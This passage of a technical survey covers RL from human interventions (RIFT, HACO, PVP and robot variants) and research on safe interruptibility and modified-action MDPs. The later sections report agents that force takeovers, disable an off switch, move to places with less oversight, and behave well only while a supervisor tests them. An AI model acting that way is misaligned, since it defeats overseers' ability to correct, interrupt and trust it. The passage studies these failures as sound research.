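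The implementation departs from the theory because using the prior policy's exact probabilities made training unstable, and performance sometimes collapsed even without any penalty for interventions. The researchers replaced those probabilities with a narrow bell curve around the prior policy's preferred action. With ω = 0.001, the resulting penalty is 0.2 times the squared distance from that action. On a control that runs from −1 to 1, the penalty for a deviation of 0.5 is 0.05 per step, compared with 1 for a stop. Unlike in the three-action example, the penalty therefore depends on which action the prior policy prefers but not on how strongly it prefers it.

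RIFT's other departure is in how it handles the end of a run. If the algorithm treats a stop as the end of all future reward, the agent learns to avoid stops even with the penalty set to zero, because stopping early loses the reward it could still have earned. When this was tested, the success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore ends the run but calculates as if it had continued, moving its estimate toward −1 + γV(s′) instead of −1, where V(s′) is the value of the next state. *Learning to Drive in a Day* did treat a takeover as the end of future reward, and that loss was the agent's only reason to avoid one.

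### Supervisors who stop good behavior

The geometric argument is simplest if the expert's policy never triggers an intervention. That assumption fails when a supervisor sometimes presses the button without cause, because then any policy can be stopped. Pronovost and colleagues varied the probability that a groundless stop would interrupt a successful run of typical length.

| Probability of a groundless stop per run | RLIF | RIFT |
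|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% ± 18 | 99% ± 0 |
| 60% | 56% ± 14 | 95% ± 2 |
| 90% | 67% ± 14 | 91% ± 3 |
| 98% | 43% ± 19 | 78% ± 7 |
| 99% | 59% ± 24 | 61% ± 17 |

RIFT tolerated a great deal of this noise but lost its advantage at 99%. These rates are the chance of at least one groundless stop in a whole run, so the chance at each step is much lower. In a run of 300 steps, a 90% rate means a chance of less than 1% per step.

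Missed stops did much less damage than groundless ones. Even when the supervisor missed 99% of the stops it should have made, RIFT succeeded 95% of the time and RLIF 20%. Missed stops only weaken the signal. At that rate, they reduce the average penalty from 1 to 0.01, which is still ten times the usual ω. A groundless stop also ends the run, so the agent gets no data on what would have come next.

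To violate the assumption about the expert, the researchers had a simulated supervisor stop the lander at vertical speeds that the expert used. This ruled out the expert's way of landing, but landing was still possible. RLIF's agents again avoided the ground. RIFT's agents learned to land in a way that neither the expert nor the prior policy had shown them, approaching very slowly and circling back for another attempt if the first one failed.

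### Priors that do not help

RIFT depends more heavily on the prior policy. With a randomly initialized network as the prior, the usual ω = 0.001 produced worse results than no prior, since the agent was penalized for departing from behavior unrelated to the task. With a good prior but ω = 100, the agent stayed close to the prior and did not improve. The one-step formula predicts this, because exp(−1/100) is about 0.99, so a stop hardly changes any probability.

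Pronovost and colleagues also trained a prior policy from scratch on the intervention penalty alone. It succeeded in about half its runs, as did the imitation-trained prior in the main lander experiment, but RIFT did not meaningfully outperform RLIF when it started from this prior. A policy that has learned only to avoid interventions is already on or near the face, so the closest point on the face is roughly where it started. The imitation-trained prior had learned from the expert's landings, which interventions alone could not convey.

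## Human-AI copilot training for driving

RIFT works only if the agent already has a policy that reflects some knowledge of the task. In copilot training, the supervisor's driving provides that knowledge, so even an untrained agent can learn to drive. The agent learns from the supervisor's corrections, the decisions to intervene and its own uninterrupted driving. Li and colleagues developed Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) in 2022 and tested it in driving simulators, and later methods build on it.

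HACO trains a driving agent under human supervision, without a reward. Li and colleagues argue that nobody can write a reward function that produces every skill a driver needs, such as overtaking, yielding, stopping in an emergency and negotiating with other cars. In an earlier method from the same group, a trained driving policy supervised the agent, and a reward function defined the task.

### The shared-control loop

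Each step of training, a tenth of a second of driving, goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state and proposes an action, which consists of one number for steering and one for accelerating or braking.
2. The supervisor watches the screen with their hands on a steering wheel. If they see danger coming, they press a paddle beside the wheel and drive with the wheel and pedals.
3. The simulator carries out the supervisor's action during a takeover and the agent's action otherwise.
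4. The system stores the state, the agent's proposal, whether the supervisor intervened and, if so, what they did.
5. The algorithm keeps updating the agent from the stored steps while the driving continues.

HG-DAgger ignores the actions the agent proposes during a takeover, but HACO compares each one with the action that the supervisor, a competent driver, takes in the same state. A 17-step takeover therefore provides 17 comparisons.

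The agent has three goals, which HACO adds together:

maximize the average of Q(s, a) + entropy − Q_int(s, a)

Q is the proxy value, a score that HACO derives from the takeovers and assigns to actions. Entropy measures how widely the agent spreads its probability over different actions. Q_int estimates the future intervention cost the agent will cause.

### A value without a reward

Two losses train the proxy value. The first applies only during takeovers, when I = 1:

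I × [Q(s, a_agent) − Q(s, a_human)]

Minimizing this loss lowers the score of the agent's proposal and raises the score of the supervisor's action. The loss comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed data sets that holds down the values of actions missing from the data. It does not apply to steps without a takeover, which make up most of the log.

The second loss covers all steps:

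[Q(s, a) − γ × average of (Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′ | s′))]²

Here a is the action the simulator carried out, s′ is the next state, and a′ is an action the agent would choose there. The loss is ordinary temporal-difference learning without the reward. The supervisor creates differences in value only during takeovers, and the loss spreads them backward to the steps that led there.

The term −α ln π raises the value of states where the agent has not settled on one action, which keeps it exploring where the human does not intervene. Li and colleagues added it because an agent that explores too little rarely reaches states with high proxy values, so those values spread to few other steps.

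They also mapped the learned proxy values by placing the car at different points in a scene. The values were very low next to a merging car and around traffic cones. At intersections without lane markings, the values formed something like an invisible lane boundary. In one scene where the agent could pass another vehicle on either side, the values were much higher on the right. The researchers attribute this to the human's preference for passing on that side, so the proxy values can reflect a driver's habits as well as their caution.

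### Charging for a takeover

An agent that only maximized the proxy value could learn to cause takeovers, because the value also reflects the good driving that follows a rescue. HACO therefore charges an intervention cost at the first step of each takeover and nothing for the rest:

cost = 1 − cos(a_agent, a_human)

The cosine compares the directions of the two actions, each drawn as an arrow with steering on one axis and acceleration on the other. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

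In the 100-step example, the car drifts toward the edge from step 40, and the supervisor takes over at step 48. Suppose that positive steering values turn the car toward the edge and that the supervisor's action is (−0.8, 0.1), a firm turn away from the edge with a little acceleration.

| Agent's proposal at step 48 | What it would do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | continue toward the edge | 1.83 |
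| (−0.4, 0.2) | steer back | 0.06 |
| (−0.08, 0.01) | steer back, ten times too weakly | 0 |

With a constant cost of 1, all three rows would have the same cost. Li and colleagues chose the cosine to allow for late reactions, so the sensible recovery in the second row has almost no cost. But that also leaves almost no cost to spread back to steps 40 to 47, where the mistake happened. Another weakness is that the cosine measures only the direction of an action, not its strength. In the third row, the agent brakes gently when the supervisor brakes hard, and its cost is zero.

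A separate value function adds up the expected costs, again by temporal-difference learning:

Q_int(s, a) = cost + γ × average of Q_int(s′, a′)

The policy then maximizes Q(s, a) − α ln π(a | s) − Q_int(s, a) over the stored states. RLIF has a counterpart only to Q_int, while HACO's proxy value Q also reflects what the supervisor did after taking over.

### What 50 minutes of supervision achieved

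Li and colleagues ran their main experiments in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road maps automatically. The agent had to reach a destination through traffic, cones and warning triangles. It received its car's speed and position, navigation information and 240 distance measurements to its surroundings. Training used 50 scenes, and testing used 50 others with no supervisor. The simulator recorded a safety violation for each collision, but HACO had no access to this information.

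The strongest reinforcement-learning baseline was soft actor-critic, the algorithm that HACO's entropy term comes from. It was trained with a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions.

| Method | Steps of data | Violations in training | Test success | Violations per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | – | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Soft actor-critic | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
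| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 0.64 | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.04 | 2.38 |
| Behavioral cloning | 36,000 | – | 0.01 | 1.00 |

HACO's training took about 50 minutes. The supervisor drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or about 14 minutes, but had to watch the whole time. The takeover rate fell as the agent improved.

The final HACO agent drove no better than the soft actor-critic agent, and both collided far more often than the human. HACO's advantage was that it had roughly 90 times fewer collisions during training, mostly because it trained for 33 times fewer steps. Per 1,000 steps, soft actor-critic had 2.8 violations and HACO had 1.0. Even with a supervisor's hands on the wheel, HACO had about one violation in every 100 seconds of driving.

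HG-DAgger and IWR were first trained on 30,000 steps of recorded human driving, because 10,000 or 20,000 steps were not enough for them to learn basic driving, while HACO started without any. Li and colleagues think HG-DAgger failed because it gave no extra weight to the few important corrections. They add that HACO also learns which actions lead to better results later in a drive, whereas imitation only matches the expert step by step.

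The HACO figures average three runs, but the other methods with a human in the loop ran only once. One person supervised each experiment. The gap between 0.83 and 0.04 is so large that a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain it, but the gap to IWR is less certain.

### Removing parts of HACO

Li and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Test success | Behavior in the test |
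|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 0.83 | usually reached the destination |
| Supervisor intervenes less often but for longer | 0.40 | reached the destination in fewer than half the drives |
| Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 0 | stayed at the starting point |
| No intervention cost | 0 | drove straight toward the road boundary |

Without the intervention cost, the agent learned to force takeovers. This looked acceptable in training because the supervisor rescued the car every time and the proxy values rose, but there was no supervisor to take over during the test.

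The constant cost produced the opposite failure. The researchers suspect that late interventions penalized acceptable actions, which left the agent without a clear signal for how to drive. The cosine-based cost reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

HACO penalizes only the first step of a takeover, so a supervisor who takes over once and drives for a minute gives one penalty, while one who takes over ten times for a few seconds each gives ten. HACO works better with many short interventions, so a supervisor who tends to keep driving for a while after each takeover would get a worse agent from the same hour of work.

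These comparisons were each run once, again because human time was limited. The two zeros are still convincing because the agents failed in characteristic ways, as well as succeeding less often. The size of the drop from 0.83 to 0.40 is much less reliable.

HACO's agents also drove more cautiously than agents trained with a reward. Supervisors usually slow the car down to rescue it, so the agents learned to drive slowly and yield often at intersections. These corrections show how to drive in an emergency, but HACO applied some of them to normal driving.

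In a second simulator, CARLA, the agent trained on a top-down view of one town and was tested in another. HACO reached a success rate of 0.35 after 8,000 steps, or ten minutes. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, needed 500,000 steps to reach the same rate and had about seven times as many safety violations per test drive (80.8 against 11.8). This supports the claim that HACO learns efficiently, but its agent still failed about two out of three test drives, so it had not learned to drive in CARLA.

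### Fixed scores instead of a ranking

HACO's first loss has no lower limit. Once the supervisor's action scores higher than the agent's, the loss is negative, and training can lower it further by pushing the scores apart. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which a team including all three HACO researchers first presented in 2023, sets fixed targets instead. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the supervisor's action a value of +1 and the overridden proposal a value of −1:

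I × {[Q(s, a_human) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_agent) + 1]²}

Expanding the squares gives twice HACO's ranking loss, 2 × [Q(s, a_agent) − Q(s, a_human)], plus the squares of both Q-values and a constant. The squared terms keep the Q-values from growing without bound.

Reward-free temporal-difference learning again spreads the values to all other steps, through a second loss:

[Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, a′)]²

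The maximum is the value of the best action in the next state.

PVP has no separate intervention cost. The −1 discourages the proposals that lead to takeovers, and it applies at every step of a takeover, not just the first. PVP also doesn't correct for late reactions. If the agent already proposes to steer back toward the lane at step 48, that proposal gets −1 while the supervisor's action gets +1, so the network has to learn opposite values for similar actions.

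Peng, Mo and colleagues explain why it is better to assign values directly to the supervisor's actions and the agent's overridden ones than to give them rewards of +1 and −1. A reward can only be used together with the state that followed the action, which is unknown for an overridden action because it never took effect. That leaves only the +1 reward. In a preliminary experiment with that reward alone, the agent learned nothing useful however much the supervisor helped, because it earned the most reward by misbehaving until the supervisor took control. Assigned values avoid the problem because they don't depend on the next state.

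Two practical changes matter as much as the new loss. First, the algorithm stores the supervisor's steps and the agent's steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store, as IWR does, so that rare but essential corrections don't get lost. Under the old scheme, agents sometimes failed to learn to accelerate at the start of a drive, despite repeated demonstrations, because the start lasts only a moment. Second, the agent always takes the action it rates highest instead of drawing one at random, because supervisors had reported that random variation in its steering was exhausting to monitor and correct.

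### How PVP compares, and with which HACO

Peng, Mo and colleagues tested PVP in MetaDrive, CARLA, the video game Grand Theft Auto V and MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent has to open a door to reach its goal. In Grand Theft Auto V, the agent learned the task in 16 minutes with 1,200 steps of human control, while a reinforcement-learning algorithm needed about 300,000 steps to reach a similar result. PVP also solved the MiniGrid task, which the standard algorithm did not.

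In MetaDrive they compared PVP with HACO on three control devices, with 40,000 steps for each.

| Device | HACO: test success | HACO: takeover rate | PVP: test success | PVP: takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 0.355 | 53% | 0.808 | 26% |
| Keyboard | 0.139 | 48% | 0.857 | 37% |
| Gamepad | 0 | 71% | 0.920 | 19% |

A plausible explanation for the gamepad result is that people tend to push the stick all the way, and HACO's unbounded loss keeps reinforcing these extreme actions, while PVP's loss stops raising their value at +1. In CARLA, HACO agents' steering on a straight road became less stable as training went on.

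But HACO does much worse in this table than in 2022, when it reached 0.83 with a steering wheel. The reruns used a batch size of 128 instead of 1,024, a learning rate three times as high, and a tenth of the original value for the setting that controls the ranking loss. HACO's inventors took part, so unfamiliarity with the method can't be the reason. PVP's 0.857 with a keyboard is about the same as HACO's original result, so the fairest reading is that PVP is less sensitive than HACO to the device and the settings, not that it drives far better.

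PVP did not drive more safely either. The agent trained with a gamepad reached its destination in 92% of test drives but averaged 1.31 safety violations per drive, so a collision evidently didn't end a drive or count as failure. The agent trained with a steering wheel averaged 1.54 violations, slightly more than the HACO rerun.

In CARLA, where agents were trained and tested in the same town, PVP's success rate was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for IWR, 0.47 for HG-DAgger and 0.40 for HACO. The success rates of the methods that ran only once are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 test drives each. PVP's lead over IWR would then be two drives.

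Removing parts of PVP lowered its performance more clearly. Without temporal-difference learning, success in MetaDrive fell from 0.857 to 0.220, so the labels at takeovers are not enough unless their values reach the other steps. In CARLA, success fell from 0.73 to 0.33 without balanced batches, to 0.33 without the agent's own steps, to 0.27 with a ranking loss like HACO's, and to 0.20 with random variation in the agent's actions. Adding the simulator's real reward did not improve performance. Each of these variants ran once, and the main results come from the best version of the agent during training, which inflates the scores of all methods.

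Five college students with driver's licenses and video game experience also trained with the methods in random order, then rated them from 1 to 5.

| Rating | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behaves as intended | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Agent learns fast and performs well | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Training is relaxing | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

HACO's low rating for stress is consistent with the complaints about jittery steering. A method that tires its supervisor is likely to get worse interventions as the session goes on, so comfort also affects data quality. PVP rates only slightly better than IWR on stress, and a sample of five participants is too small to show whether the difference is real.

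Peng, Mo and colleagues encouraged the students to intervene in danger, when the car broke traffic rules, and whenever they would have driven differently. The absence of takeovers is therefore more informative than it would be if the students had intervened only to prevent crashes.

### How much the supervisor can guarantee

PVP comes with a bound on how often the shared driving violates the supervisor's intentions during training. Let κ be the probability per step that the agent does something undesirable and the supervisor lets it pass. Let ε be the probability that the supervisor's own action is undesirable, and ψ the takeover rate. The expected number of violations, with later ones counting for less, is then at most

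(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

In the bound on violations during training, the rate of missed interventions counts in full, while the supervisor's own error rate is weighted by the share of time they drive. If both rates (κ and ε) are 0.001 and the supervisor drives 37% of the time, the bound allows about 1.4 violations per 1,000 steps. HACO had 30 violations in 30,000 steps, or 1 per 1,000, which is of the same order. In practice the bound mostly restates how attentive the supervisor is, and it doesn't apply once the agent drives alone.

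Li and colleagues earlier proved a similar bound for HACO, with an extra term for how wide a range of actions the supervisor tolerates. One step of that proof holds only if the agent's probability density never exceeds 1. An agent that has settled on a narrow range of actions breaks this condition and may choose a bad action almost every time, even if that action is a tiny part of what the supervisor tolerates. The PVP version avoids the problem by defining κ using the actions the agent proposes.

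### Adding the drivers behind

HACO's supervisor looks after one car. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, wanted the agent to be considerate to the traffic behind it too. They kept HACO's three goals and added a fourth, a low *disturbance cost*. The algorithm predicts how the drivers behind will respond to the agent's current action, using a standard formula for how people follow the car in front. It then compares their average speed now with their predicted speed shortly afterward:

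disturbance cost = 1 − exp(−(predicted speed − current speed))

The agent receives a penalty only when its acceleration crosses a threshold, so slight corrections go unpenalized. As printed, the formula gives a negative penalty, in effect a reward, when the drivers behind slow down. This can't be intended, because the researchers want to discourage sudden braking, so the working version presumably handles the sign differently.

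With one experienced driver supervising, the agent reached a test success rate of 0.85 after 30,000 steps, 7,759 of them taken by the human. Huang and colleagues measured 0.83 for HACO, a difference well within the variation between runs. In CARLA the figures were 0.38 and 0.35 respectively. The new cost did reduce the disturbance rate, to about 2% compared with 3.8% for HACO. Without that cost, the success rate was still 0.85 but the disturbance rate rose to 3.5%. The agent therefore learned something from the prediction that it did not learn from the supervisor's takeovers, but the method reintroduced a hand-written objective, which HACO was meant to avoid.

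The paper also repeats HACO's comparisons. The agent again didn't move when the takeover cost was constant, and again drove toward the boundary when the cost was removed. With rarer interventions, the success rate was 0.397, exactly as in the HACO paper. Single runs with different supervisors would normally give different rates, so the repetition adds little independent evidence.

### Fifteen minutes on a physical robot

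All of these agents drove in simulators. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, moved PVP to two physical robots: a four-legged one and a wheeled delivery robot. Their version, PVP4Real, trains the value function as before but adds behavioral cloning to the policy's loss:

−Q(s, a) − I × ln π(a_human | s)

The first part makes the agent prefer actions with high proxy values. The second makes it more likely to repeat the supervisor's corrections, which keeps the policy close to actions the supervisor has shown. This matters when the value function has been trained on too little data to be reliable for other actions.

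In one task, the delivery robot had to drive down a corridor 20 meters long and 2.5 meters wide, avoiding objects and people, with only color and depth images as input. In the other task, each robot had to follow a walking person at a distance of about four meters, using a box that a separate program drew around the person in the camera image. Each robot started untrained and learned from 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes under supervision. The whole process took less than 15 minutes.

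The researchers ran 20 trials of each test to compare the result with behavioral cloning from about 2,000 steps of human demonstration. The table shows the corridor tests and the hardest following test.

| Test | Behavioral cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: moving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: static obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
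| Following, delivery robot: sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
| Following, four-legged robot: sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

Nobody had demonstrated the sharp turn in training. The cloned policy failed because of distribution shift, since a person who steers well rarely loses sight of the target and so rarely demonstrates what to do when that happens. The robot did lose the target during shared control, so the supervisor's corrections covered that situation. The cloned policy also got stuck facing walls in the corridor.

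These are strong results for seven minutes of supervision, but behavioral cloning is a weak baseline. The robot trials did not include HG-DAgger, HACO or the original PVP, so they show that learning from takeovers beats copying demonstrations, but not which copilot method is best. The researchers compared copilot methods only in MetaDrive, where a trained driving policy acted as the supervisor and took over whenever it gave the agent's action a probability below 0.05. PVP4Real completed more of the task than HACO and EIL with less intervention, and it needed less intervention than PVP. Because this supervisor never got tired or reacted late, the comparison provides little evidence of how the methods would rank with a human supervisor.

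The robots also moved slowly enough, in spaces confined enough, for one person to keep training safe. On public roads, supervision has to last much longer than seven minutes. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), which applies human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning to real-world driving, describes continuous oversight as a heavy burden on operators and an obstacle to large-scale use.

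## Who gets the credit when the supervisor overrides an action

HACO's agent learned to force takeovers when it wasn't penalized for them, and any method that learns values from supervised runs can run into the same problem. The log of an overridden step contains the action the agent proposed, the action that took effect and a single outcome, so the algorithm's designer has to decide which action gets the credit.

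### Four ways to record an override

In an invented example, an agent approaching a bend can keep its lane or drift. Keeping the lane leads to a return of 0.8. If the agent drifts, the supervisor takes over and steers back, and the return is 1.0 because the supervisor drives better than the half-trained agent. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways to record such a step. The table applies them with a penalty of 0.5.

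| What the algorithm records | Value of keeping the lane | Value of drifting | Value of steering back |
|---|---|---|---|
| proposed action with the outcome | 0.8 | 1.0 | – |
| proposed action with the outcome minus the penalty | 0.8 | 0.5 | – |
| executed action with the outcome | 0.8 | unchanged | 1.0 |
| both the penalized proposal and the executed action | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the agent learns to drift. The penalty in the second row reverses this, but only because it exceeds 0.2, the supervisor's advantage over the agent. A penalty of 0.1 would leave drifting at 0.9, and the agent would still drift. If the rescue returned 1.4, even a penalty of 0.5 would be too small, so a more skillful supervisor requires a larger penalty.

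Recording the executed action is accurate, since steering back produced the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for systems that replace unsafe actions automatically. But the agent learns nothing about drifting, so the value of drifting stays at its initial guess or at whatever a neural network infers from similar actions. The 1.0 for steering back also reflects the supervisor's later driving, which the agent may not match. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) updates the agent from the executed action and warns that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy, so the *shield*, the program that replaces them, has to stay on after training.

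In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake while a shield calculated the risk of a collision and blocked dangerous moves. Some agents also received a penalty of 100 for each blocked move, the same as for losing the game. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without.

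| Training | Wins with the shield | Wins without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 913 | 870 |
| strict shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 |
| strict shield, with penalty | 919 | 776 |
| lenient shield, with penalty | 925 | 741 |

The penalty recovered less than half of the loss. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the agents struggled to learn from it because it applied to moves that might lead to a collision later, whereas the unshielded agent experienced actual collisions. Learning from collisions is acceptable in Snake but not on a road. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty did improve training in experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, but their safety systems are meant to stay on permanently.

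### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) asks how to keep interruptions from influencing what an agent learns. It assumes that the designer has written a correct reward function, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside how long each job takes, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the designer considers the outdoor job more important.

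Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy and not as an event in its environment. The probability of action a in state s becomes

θ × I(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, and π_INT is the policy imposed during an interruption, such as backing away from a cliff. I(s) is the probability of an interruption in state s, and θ, which is at most 1, limits how often interruptions take effect.

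An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of I and π_INT, θ can rise toward 1 in a way that still lets the agent learn the policy that would be best without interruptions. More exactly, if interruptions stopped at time t, the agent's value from then on would approach that of the best policy as t grows. A weaker version requires only that the average shortfall from the best policy's value vanish.

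An agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives fails this test. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent can either earn 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it or go somewhere else and earn 1 per step. Without interruptions, going is better, with a value of 2 against 1.8. But if at least half of the attempts to interrupt the agent there take effect, and it gets no reward on an interrupted step, going is worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays where nobody interrupts it.

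Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, passes the test under certain conditions. It updates its estimate for the executed action toward

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning's update uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the supervisor lets the agent take it. Sarsa's update uses the value of the next action actually executed. If the agent's choice in the next state is worth 1, the supervisor's substitute is worth 0, and the supervisor steps in half the time, Q-learning values the next state at 1 and Sarsa values it at 0.5 on average. Sarsa is therefore not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with Safe Sarsa, which draws the next action for the update from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor has overridden it.

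The proofs require:

- a finite number of states, each reachable from every other;
- bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace;
- random exploration that fades away, but slowly enough that the system still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The last condition is the reason for θ, because if an interruption always took effect, the agent would never find out what the blocked action leads to. In one schedule that works, θ = 1 − c/log t at step t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions still fail at step one million. With c = 0.01, only 0.07% fail, but the agent gets far less data about the blocked actions. The guarantee therefore depends on the agent sometimes reaching the outcome the supervisor wanted to prevent and always being able to recover from it, which excludes the irreversible catastrophes for which supervisors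 are most needed.

Orseau and Armstrong extend the weaker form of the result to an idealized agent, one no computer could run, that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible. Another open problem is how an agent should handle interruptions it knows are coming, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. The agent can't just ignore such an interruption, because it should prepare for it as well as accept it.

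### Which algorithms ignore overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalizes this analysis with the *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds to the usual model a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who examines an agent before letting it act. It also covers damaged motors and other unintended changes to actions.

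How a learner responds to overrides depends on what its algorithm optimizes. Q-learning ignores them and converges to the best policy for a world without overrides. So does Virtual Sarsa, which is essentially Safe Sarsa. Ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa, accounts for overrides in later steps but not in the current one, so it has an incentive to move to places with less oversight. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and keep those that get more reward, adapt to overrides in every way that increases reward. They also have an incentive to change the policy itself so that it doesn't trigger an override.

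The main experiment shows how much these responses can differ. An agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In either place it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, the reward is 0 for doing the task properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

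| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | does the task properly | exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | reality | does the task properly | does the task properly | 1.8 |

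For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same policy. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well only during the test. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable even though they get the least reward, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

Two small grid worlds show the drawbacks of ignoring modifications. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the switch, but they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

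An algorithm can handle both the whisky and the off switch correctly if the designer chooses how to record each modification. For the whisky, the log should pair the outcome with the action the agent proposed, so that Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid it. For the off switch, the log should pair the outcome with the executed action, so that Q-learning ignores the modification and does not learn to avoid it. This works only if the modification depends solely on the current state and the action the agent chooses there, so it would not help with a supervisor who tests the whole policy in advance.

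These results cover small problems that the algorithms can explore completely. In a further test, REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm in the same family as PPO, behaved differently from all the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt left the study of its exact behavior to future work.

### Ignoring supervisors or avoiding them

An agent that ignores interruptions has no incentive to disable its off switch, but it also doesn't learn from interruptions. The Q-learning agent in the simulation experiment kept proposing the exploit after the supervisor had repeatedly aborted it. Such an agent needs a correct reward function to learn what it could have learned from the supervisor's objections, and the supervisor's workload may not fall.

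A penalty makes the agent learn from the supervisor's objection, but it also teaches the agent to avoid interventions. Using Q-learning doesn't prevent this, because the penalty is part of the reward. Suppose that in the bend from the first example, roadworks force the supervisor to take over half the time whatever the agent does. With a penalty of 0.5, an agent that keeps its lane there gets 0.8 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.65 on average. A detour worth 0.7, on which nobody intervenes, is now worth more. The agent learns to avoid roadworks even though its driving was not at fault, much as the warehouse robot learned to avoid rain.

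A penalty is therefore safest when the agent's own mistakes cause nearly all the interventions and it can avoid them only by doing the task better. Lane keeping on a quiet road comes close to meeting these conditions, since the agent can't reach the supervisor's controls. An agent that can choose where to work, disable a monitor or behave differently during tests could avoid interventions without doing the task better. Even a simple agent may find a way to do this, as the RLIF lander did when it avoided emergency stops by staying off the ground.

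### Rewarding the rescue but not the mistake

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a bonus for intervention steps instead of a penalty for causing them. The task's own reward is usually 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and a robot that explores at random may take a very long time to find it. The supervisor's corrections are often clumsy but usually lead somewhere useful, so the bonus encourages the agent to explore there.

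A bonus for being rescued could invite the same misbehavior that led Peng, Mo and colleagues to reject a +1 reward for the supervisor's actions. Q-OIL avoids this with two *critics*, networks that estimate Q-values. Their targets are

task critic: r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

The bonus b applies only to steps in which the human was in control, and a′ is an action from the agent's own policy. The agent chooses actions to which the optimistic critic assigns high values, with a small extra incentive to copy the corrections. Both targets use the task critic's value for the next step, which doesn't include the bonus, so the bonus can't spread to earlier steps.

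In the 100-step example, suppose b is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the run earns no task reward. With a single critic, the bonuses for the correction add up to a value of 0.83 at step 48, where the takeover starts. Temporal-difference learning then gives the last step of the drift a value of 0.75 and the first, step 40, a value of 0.36. Lane keeping that leads to no takeover is worth 0, so the agent would learn to drift. With two critics, each correction step is worth 0.1 and the drift is worth 0.

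Teegavarapu and colleagues showed the same effect in a 20 × 20 grid where the agent had to reach a goal with help from an imperfect expert. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily toward the goal. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL's success rate hardly changed as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5, but the single-critic version failed when the bonus was high.

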